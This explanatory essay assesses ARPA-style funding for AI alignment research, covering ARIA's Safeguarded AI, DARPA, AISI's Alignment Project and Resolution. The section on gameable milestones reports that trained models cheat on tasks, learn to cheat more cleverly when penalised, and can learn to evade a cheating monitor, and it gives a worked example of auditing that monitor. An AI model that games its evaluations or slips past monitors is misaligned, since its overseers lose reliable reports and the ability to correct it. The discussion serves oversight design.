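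Computing is expected to take a large part of the money. ARIA allows each team an average of up to £200,000 of computing per sprint, and there is room for eight sprints between September 2026 and the end of November 2027. The total of up to £1.6 million is more than half the budget of an average project. Teams typically have only two to four people.

If the first projects started on time, their first sprint ended in late October. In early December, ARIA's web page described the possible benefits of success but gave no results. ARIA was still accepting proposals from new blue teams and reviewing them every quarter. The first deadline was 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. A team that applies much later will have time for only a few sprints before the programme ends.

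### Who runs the programme?

Dalrymple became Technical Advisor when Ammann replaced him as Programme Director. ARIA said Ammann had in effect been running the programme alongside him, and that the contracts and objectives for tooling would not change. In June 2026 the programme's web page listed both in these roles.

In early December the same page listed no Programme Director. It listed Dalrymple, still as Technical Advisor, two support staff, and a Science and Technology Lead, Agustín Martínez Suñe, who had earlier defended guaranteed safe AI against Dickson's criticism. Ammann was not on the list, although ARIA's announcement of her appointment was still further down the page. ARIA didn't explain her absence there or say who was in charge. She may have left, changed jobs, or simply been omitted.

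The uncertainty matters because the cybersecurity teams need the programme to approve a new target every eight weeks. If Ammann has left, Safeguarded AI will need its third director in a year, and the programme has about a year left.

Between June and September 2026, ARIA also moved the programme from the Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space to Trust Everything, Everywhere, which also includes Scaling Trust. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* for Scaling Trust, that programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal with one another securely on people's behalf. Some of its teams are building open-source software, including sandboxes that use a sealed-off part of a processor to keep data private. Another team is putting watermarks into the movements of robots. Two theory teams are studying whether confidentiality can be built into an AI model, and how to train models that give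 a checkable proof with each answer. The tools will compete in an Arena, where other participants try to defeat them, and new teams can apply every quarter. Both programmes are interested in proofs and in containing agents, but Scaling Trust is mainly about agents that belong to different people who may not trust each other.

### A quick correction or a change of goal?

Supporters of the ARPA model can cite the canceled grant as a good example of it. Dalrymple had designed the programme around a specialised machine-learning team and dropped the idea before paying for anything beyond the proposals. Elliott, at DARPA, spent at least $10 million on his language software before replacing it. Members of a conventional review panel would have been asked to find the best applicant and would have had little reason to ask whether the competition was still worth holding.

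A panel can still reject every applicant, and Dalrymple expected to do that anyway. His real advantage was that ARIA could then spend the £18 million on another part of the same programme without starting again. The decision was also easy because ARIA had no contract to break and no research team to disband, so it doesn't show how readily ARIA would stop a project already running.

The case against the redirection is that ARIA has stopped trying to answer its original question. The theorists are still working on how to specify safety in the real world, but ARIA canceled the team that would have tested whether an AI with proven safety can be competitive. The cybersecurity projects can test demand for the approach only in software.

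Software is also where the approach was least in doubt. HACMS had already shown that verified code could resist skilled attackers, and Dalrymple's critics mostly objected that nobody can model the physical world well enough. The eight cybersecurity projects could all succeed without weakening that objection.

ARIA's reasoning may also count against its new plan. It is supposed to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it, and it gave up on the machine-learning team because companies would develop the skills anyway. But companies are now verifying software too. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, lists several start-ups that hope to do it with AI, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. ARIA can reply that companies will choose paying customers or famous software over old control systems in waterworks. DeepMind's researchers also say they are a long way from verifying all the world's software. The reply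 is convincing only if ARIA's teams choose targets that companies neglect, and Android, which belongs to Google, is not an obvious one.

Cancelling the £18 million grant looks right on the evidence so far. Dropping the grid work is harder to defend, because general models can't measure how often a transformer fails, and nine teams had already done the groundwork. For roughly the price of one cybersecurity project, ARIA could have paid one of those teams to test a verified controller in simulation against the controllers grid operators use now. The new thesis leaves open another call for applications in 2027, but the programme ends that year, so a team would have only months to build and test anything.

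## Which features of the model carry over to alignment research?

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) define the ARPA model by its flexible administration and by program directors' authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them actively. They think it suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies, in fields where the existing system for developing new ideas is inefficient. Fuchs had studied DARPA, and Goldstein and Kearney had studied ARPA-E, so these conditions come from people who know the agencies well. But the conditions are still a judgment, and nobody can measure precisely how well a field meets them.

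Alignment has a mission in the broad sense, but researchers disagree about what it requires. In AE Studio's *AICRAFT* (2026), the company invited alignment researchers to submit ideas for its engineers to test with DARPA's money. One reader asked which problem the funders had in mind. They might want more reliable versions of current language models, a way to align superhuman programming systems that would then build aligned AI, or a different kind of AI that is easier to align. Each goal would need its own program, and success in one might be worthless to someone who thinks another is the right goal.

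**An early stage.** Economists often plot a technology's progress as an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. Azoulay and colleagues place ARPA programs near the bottom of the curve. Researchers disagree about whether alignment is still at that stage. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in March 2026 that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, who designed Safeguarded AI, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress, from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Six months later, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that his company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, according to Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising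 concerns?* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that no laboratory had sufficiently solved alignment.

These people may be talking about different technologies. Methods for making chatbots follow instructions are well up the S-curve, and companies pay to improve them because customers notice. Methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors are near the bottom, if they are on a curve at all. Placing a technology on an S-curve also requires a measure of its performance. Battery researchers can plot the energy stored per kilogram, but alignment researchers have no comparable common measure. Narrower tasks, such as detecting planted objectives, do have one, and current auditing methods leave plenty of room for improvement.

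**An inefficient system.** Lack of money is a weaker argument for a new agency than it used to be. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Other obstacles remain. AE Studio believes that most alignment researchers don't have enough engineers to test their ideas. Fist, Khan and colleagues observe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about AI systems doing AI research stays inside companies. A program manager who could bring together a theorist, an engineering team and a developer would probably help more than another source of grants.

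### Discretion and fixed terms

A program manager with discretion over funding could back an approach to alignment that most reviewers dislike, and could require several teams to build parts that fit together. The danger is that the manager is wrong about the whole approach. A mistaken theory of alignment might pass every test that its supporters think of, whereas an engineer with a mistaken theory of armour finds out when the armour fails. ARPA-E's program directors often funded proposals that reviewers had scored low, and those projects did about as well as the others. But the evaluators judged them by papers, patents and early commercial progress, none of which would reveal a wrong theory of alignment.

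Some funders outside the ARPA agencies also give their staff discretion over grants. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. To add something to this, an ARPA agency would have to closely manage the technical work after funding it.

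An agency can guard against one program manager's blind spots by appointing several who disagree. It could give one budget to someone who thinks present methods will work on much more capable systems and another to someone who is trying to show that they won't. DARPA has nearly 100 program managers, so it can tolerate a few bad theories, but a small alignment agency with only one manager would depend entirely on that person's theory.

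Fixed terms would bring in people with recent experience of frontier models, which is valuable when a manager's knowledge can go out of date within a year or two. But a manager who will need another job in three years might hesitate to fund a test that could embarrass a possible employer, which in AI safety could well be a frontier developer. A waiting period before joining a developer would reduce this conflict of interest but make the job harder to fill. Changes of management can also interrupt the work. Safeguarded AI changed its director after two years, and DARPA's stop-and-start support for AI disrupted the researchers who depended on it.

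### Can an agency hire the program managers?

Public agencies can rarely match what frontier developers pay, and even well-funded nonprofits have trouble doing so. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, pays well above academic and nonprofit norms but won't match the shares that frontier companies offer, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August 2026 that Resolution was nonetheless approaching 30 staff in its first couple of months, partly because it had merged with another research group. Some good researchers will evidently take less money for work they believe in. However, Resolution's staff joined to do research, and a program manager mostly has to plan and supervise other people's research.

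Paying an alignment specialist $500,000 a year above the normal salary would add a little more than 1 per cent to the $43 million a year that a DARPA program manager oversees on average. Pay rules are a bigger obstacle than cost, and a new agency would probably need exemptions like those Congress gave DARPA. Shares are harder to deal with, because a program manager who keeps shares in an AI developer has a financial interest in the results, while one who has to sell them may give up far more than a year's salary.

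ARPA agencies usually try to make up for lower salaries by offering authority. A researcher at an AI developer may have more computing power but less freedom to choose a direction for a dozen teams. That freedom can attract the right person, but the job also takes that person away from research, and Coefficient Giving says that AI safety already has more promising projects than people to work on them. If the new manager would otherwise have led one team and now supervises ten, those ten would have to become about 10 per cent more productive to make up for the lost team. A good manager could easily achieve that, but a bad one might slow the ten teams down, which would add to the loss.

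### Milestones that can be gamed

Milestones would require an alignment team to state in advance what it expects to achieve, and would give the funder regular chances to change course. But people can meet a target without solving the problem behind it. Martin Marietta did this when it met the benchmarks for DARPA's robotic vehicle with as little new technology as possible.

In alignment research, the model under study can also cheat to score well. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarise the evidence that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center and was head of safety at CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre.

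Suppose a model cheats on 25 of every 100 programming tasks and a monitor catches 80 per cent of the cheating, so the measured rate is 20 per cent. A team then trains the model against the monitor until the measured rate falls to the team's milestone of 5 per cent. The team meets that milestone whether the model now cheats on only about six tasks in 100 or still cheats on 25 and has learned to get past the monitor on 20 of them.

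The reply is to test the monitor as well as the model. Examiners could take a random sample of the tasks that the monitor passed and check each one thoroughly, with more time and better tools than the monitor has. In the bad case, 20 of every 95 passed tasks contain cheating, so the chance that a random sample of 20 tasks contains none is:

(75/95)²⁰ ≈ 0.009

The examiners would almost certainly discover the problem, provided they recognise cheating. They are less likely to recognise it as models become more capable than the people checking them. Researchers can study such cases with a known right answer by using "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately misaligned, though planted faults may not resemble accidental ones.

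Repeated tests create another weakness. Imagine a worthless detector that guesses whether each of 20 models has a hidden objective, and passes if it gets at least 15 right. It has about a 2 per cent chance. If its makers can submit two versions a day, as teams in TrojAI could, and every version guesses afresh, the chance that at least one of 60 versions passes within a month is:

1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.71

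On 20 new models, the winning version would again have only a 2 per cent chance. An alignment program could therefore let teams practise as often as they like but take the final test only once, on models they have never seen.

Theoretical research needs a different sort of milestone. A funder could ask for either a proof or a counterexample by a certain date and treat both as success. The team would then have less reason to hide bad news, because it could earn its next payment even by refuting its own idea. Resolution has described its own aim similarly, as progress towards more reliable alignment or evidence of why alignment is hard.

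### Rival teams, independent tests and early stopping

Funding rival teams protects a program against betting on the wrong method. If three approaches each have a 30 per cent chance of success and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But rival approaches often share an assumption. If all three rely on the model's written reasoning being honest, and it isn't, all three will fail. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 30 per cent. An alignment program manager should therefore choose teams whose assumptions differ, even if that means passing over the second-best version of a popular idea.

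Competition has drawbacks in a field this small, because each team needs its own experienced people and rivals may keep useful results to themselves. Combining detectors from different teams helped in TrojAI, which is a reason to reward teams for what they add to the combined result. HACMS set its teams against hackers instead of one another, and an alignment program could similarly set its teams against a group that builds models to escape detection.

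Independent testing carries over best of these features. TrojAI and IARPA's forecasting tournament both showed that outsiders can compare teams on the same problems without relying on the teams' own reports. The main weakness of such tests in alignment would be the choice of test cases, because even a fair test gives wrong results if the models are unrealistic. Testing would also be expensive. IARPA once spent a quarter of its budget on testing, and the same share of Safeguarded AI's £59 million would be nearly £15 million.

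Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could be one of the testers. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to top models. AISI also funds alignment research, so it would be better placed to test another agency's program than to examine its own grants.

Early termination would stop a team from spending three years on a method that a new model makes obsolete in the first year. ARIA's decision to abandon its machine-learning grant is the clearest example in AI safety, though ARIA had no contract to break. Stopping a team that has already hired people is harder. Alignment researchers who lose their funding may go to an AI developer and work on capabilities, a loss that energy or aircraft agencies don't have to consider in the same way. A few months' guaranteed salary after a project ends would give them time to find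 other safety work.

Managers could also stop a slow idea too soon. ARPA-E's staff tended to cut projects that then produced little, but nobody knows what those projects would have produced with full funding. This uncertainty is greater for theory, where months without a result may mean the question is hard or the approach is hopeless. An agency could use strict stopping rules for projects that build tools and give theorists a longer first phase.

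### Models and computing power

Much alignment research needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, which developers control. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's view that frontier developers are uniquely positioned to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models, but that independent research is also essential. A developer that gives researchers access to a model can withdraw that access, forbid them to publish certain results, or replace the model in the middle of an experiment.

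Companies have no legal duty to disclose most of the information about how they automate AI research, according to Fist and colleagues. They want companies to publish more of it, but they advise against making technical disclosure compulsory and would limit legal requirements to matters such as risk management and serious incidents. Publication would help an alignment program choose its problems but would not give outside researchers a model to experiment on.

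A program manager could respond by negotiating access to the developer's models before funding anyone. The agreement would name the models, specify whether researchers may study their internal activity, keep each version available for a set time, and protect the right to publish unfavourable results. If the agency could not get such an agreement, it would find out before hiring any teams. Researchers could then do most of their work on models with public weights and use the developer's model for a final check. Some alignment research needs less help from developers. Resolution, for example, wants computing power for AI-assisted theory and for small and medium experiments, and plans no large training runs.

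Developers have reasons to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support AISI's fund for outside alignment research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and says it has no influence on which projects get the money. That may well be true, but a program that needed a developer's money as well as its models would find it harder to publish a result the developer disliked. A public agency should therefore pay for the research itself and ask companies only for access to their models.

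### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Some of the best-known safety research has made AI more useful and so encouraged companies to build more of it. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses that people prefer. It gave developers a practical way to make models follow instructions. Christiano and Wiblin describe it as a key technique that made ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT set off a commercial race.

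The problem can be visible in a proposal. In one AISI-funded project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. In the discussion of *Important news for AI alignment*, a forum post about an IARPA funding opportunity, one commenter raised a similar worry, saying they thought the supposed alignment research sounded like capabilities research.

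A strict rule against any work that might improve capabilities would exclude too much, because a system that does what people want is more useful almost by definition. It would also favour methods that nobody wants to adopt. A better test is what would happen without the program. Suppose a method makes training both faster and more predictable. If developers would find the faster method within three months anyway, publishing it brings the capability gain forward by at most three months. If they had no plans to make training more predictable, the safety gain might otherwise be years away. A program manager could ask applicants to estimate in their proposals how soon each gain would come without the program.

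The researchers have an incentive to give favourable estimates, so someone outside the project should check those estimates. The program could also compare models at equal levels of capability to find out whether a method makes them safer or only more capable in general. If a method mainly improves general capability, a company can pay for the work. If it greatly improves both safety and capability, the agency may have to restrict publication, as Dalrymple planned to do with the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. This would slow the capability gain but also keep other safety researchers from using or checking the method.

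### A 42-month program in a field that moves every month

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It found that this length doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the doubling time is now roughly four months, and AISI found 4.2 months using METR's stricter measure, which requires models to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Fist and colleagues give doubling times of seven months for software and five for cybersecurity.

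If the length of task doubles every *d* months, it grows over *m* months by a factor of:

2^(*m*/*d*)

A 42-month program is within DARPA's usual range of three to five years. Over that period, a seven-month doubling time would produce six doublings, or 64-fold growth, while a four-month doubling time would produce ten and a half, or about 1,450-fold growth.

| Length of work | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5 months | Every 4 months |
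|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 12 | 23 |
| 42 months | 64 | 340 | 1,450 |

A program that started with models able to do 16-hour tasks would end, at the slower rate, with models able to do 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work. At the faster rate, the tasks would take a person more than 11 years. An alignment method chosen in the first month would have to work on AI agents that had been acting without supervision for far longer than any in the original experiments.

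These numbers are too uncertain to serve as a forecast. In May 2026 METR called estimates above about sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the whole calculation lies beyond the range of the data. Two months earlier, METR had corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks also come largely from software, where answers are easy to check. A 64-fold increase in task length doesn't make a model 64 times harder to align. A test for one hidden behaviour might work equally well on the earlier and later models, or fail completely after a single change in how developers train them.

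Shorter phases solve part of the problem. Task length would have grown between 6-fold and 23-fold over each of HACMS's 18-month phases. It would grow 3-fold to 8-fold over AI Forge's 12-month projects, and less than 3-fold over a six-month phase. A manager could choose new test models at the start of every phase and drop methods that no longer worked. But short phases leave little time to hire a team, and some questions in alignment theory may take years regardless of phase length. If every phase starts with a new method, the program may also produce only a series of short studies, with no method developed far enough to use.

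A long program could keep the same research question while moving to newer models. Suppose a method for finding hidden objectives detects 90 per cent of them in the first generation of models, 84 per cent in the second and 70 per cent in the third. The trend suggests that the method will soon be useless, even though its makers could still present 70 per cent as a good result. A milestone that limited how far the detection rate could fall between generations would catch this. Teams could start by testing their methods on several generations of older models, which would take weeks instead of years. AI systems may also speed up alignment research. Resolution is relying on this for its theoretical work, though developers can use the same systems to build more capable models.

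### Peer review and focused organisations

UK AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund that started in July 2025, chooses projects by peer review. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to do the work with the funding it requests. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigns to them. A panel that excludes those sponsors assesses the final versions. Applicants therefore get some of the help that a DARPA program manager provides, but from someone who does not decide which projects to fund.

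The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour, since its designers can choose what it forgets. In another, LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

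Focused research organisations have nearly the opposite design. *Focused Research Organizations* (Marblestone et al., 2025) describes them as nonprofit start-ups that each try to remove one bottleneck in research. They make tools, datasets and processes that are neither profitable enough for a company nor publishable enough for an academic (Federation of American Scientists, *Focused Research Organizations*). Marblestone and his co-author Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to create them. One of its organisations, E11 Bio, is trying to make it a hundred times cheaper to map the wiring of a brain. An agency can also use this design. ARIA helped Convergent Research launch the first two in Britain (ARIA, 2026).

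Resolution is the nearest large example in alignment, although it doesn't call itself a focused research organisation and works on more than one problem.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
| Recipients | 60 projects | One organisation, with a small budget for grants to others |
| Time to a decision | Nearly seven months from launch to the announcement of grants | Six weeks from first conversation to grant |
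| Stated conditions | Monthly payments against milestone reports, and a final report | Conditional money depends on hiring and computing needs |

**Speed.** AISI planned to tell applicants to its Alignment Project its decisions by 19 November 2025, but the first grants came on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Even with that delay, the fund took about as long as Ranka allowed for DARPA to turn an approved program into contracts, so peer review isn't always the slow part. Resolution got its money far faster, but it then had to build an organisation, while many of the Alignment Project's researchers already had laboratories and colleagues.

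The Alignment Project can support dozens of ideas at once, which is sensible when nobody knows which discipline will supply the answer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, describes the research agenda as surprisingly theoretical and broad, and the original £15 million as not very large. Nobody in the Alignment Project has a DARPA program manager's power to make 60 separate projects fit together. A focused organisation can do this because everyone works for it, but it needs a definable bottleneck to work on. In alignment, a large, regularly updated collection of models with planted objectives would be a good project for such an organisation, because many teams need one, few companies would profit from it, and maintaining it wouldn't produce many papers.

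**Accountability.** AISI has published its criteria and the winners' names, and it can withhold payments from a team that doesn't report progress. But its own staff review the final reports, and each of the fund's contributors may score applications by its own criteria. A focused organisation with a single numerical goal is easier for outsiders to judge at the end. Before then, they have no rival to compare it with, and a funder that has paid for an entire organisation may be reluctant to close it. The Institute for Progress, which favours funding independent organisations, argues that private management is more efficient, but the public has less say in how private organisations use the money.

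The Alignment Project also shows how quickly public funding can change. In February 2026 AISI promised another round that summer. By August it had said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Proposals for an ARPA-style alignment funder

AE Studio hopes that DARPA itself will become a major funder of alignment. Its AICRAFT project is a DARPA seedling to test whether ordinary machine-learning engineers can make alignment researchers more productive. AE Studio planned to select six researchers and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would spend about four hours in total and receive $1,000. The most promising pilot could be extended by three months.

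The company argues that many more people can do machine-learning engineering than can do alignment research, so engineers could test ideas that would otherwise wait for years. It also thinks that the armed forces will pay for alignment because they can't use a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. Finally, it argues that successful pilots would support a case for government funding on a scale that philanthropy couldn't reach. That looks weaker now that Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in a year. The argument about engineers is more persuasive, and two weeks is short enough for the models to change very little. A failed pilot would be hard to interpret, though, because a good idea can fail when the engineers testing it are new to the subject.

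The announcement drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter, who strongly opposes war, said armed forces are the worst possible users of AI in terms of misuse, and that a system aligned with an army's wishes could be extremely dangerous. One reply pointed out that DARPA was funding AICRAFT from its basic science budget, which covers research without a particular application. Another argued that the military will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, so refusing would only make its systems less safe. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because the budget category doesn't limit what DARPA may later do with the results, and refusing could still slow the military down if the researchers' skills are as scarce as AE Studio says.

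Other readers asked who would judge the ideas, who would decide whether to expand the project, and who would own the data and code. AE Studio said it would choose the ideas itself and wanted ones that nobody else would test, but it declined to give more specific criteria. This kind of discretion is normal in an ARPA program, but it is less comfortable when a contractor exercises it, because the legislature can at least question a public official.

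Fist and colleagues recommend a wider set of preparations for AI that automates AI research, and two of their seven policy areas could suit an ARPA program. They want the United States to speed up work on technology that helps society withstand disruption, and on verification technology, which would help countries that distrust each other check that both are keeping an AI agreement. Verification would be easier to turn into a program, because an independent team could play a cheating country and try to hide a large training run from the inspectors.

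Philanthropists may fund this kind of work before a new public agency can. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to found ambitious AI safety organisations, including staff who now work at frontier companies. It can offer higher salaries than most governments and decide within weeks. A new public agency would need to offer something that a foundation can't, such as tests on classified systems, a government customer for the results, or enough political influence to get a developer to open its models.
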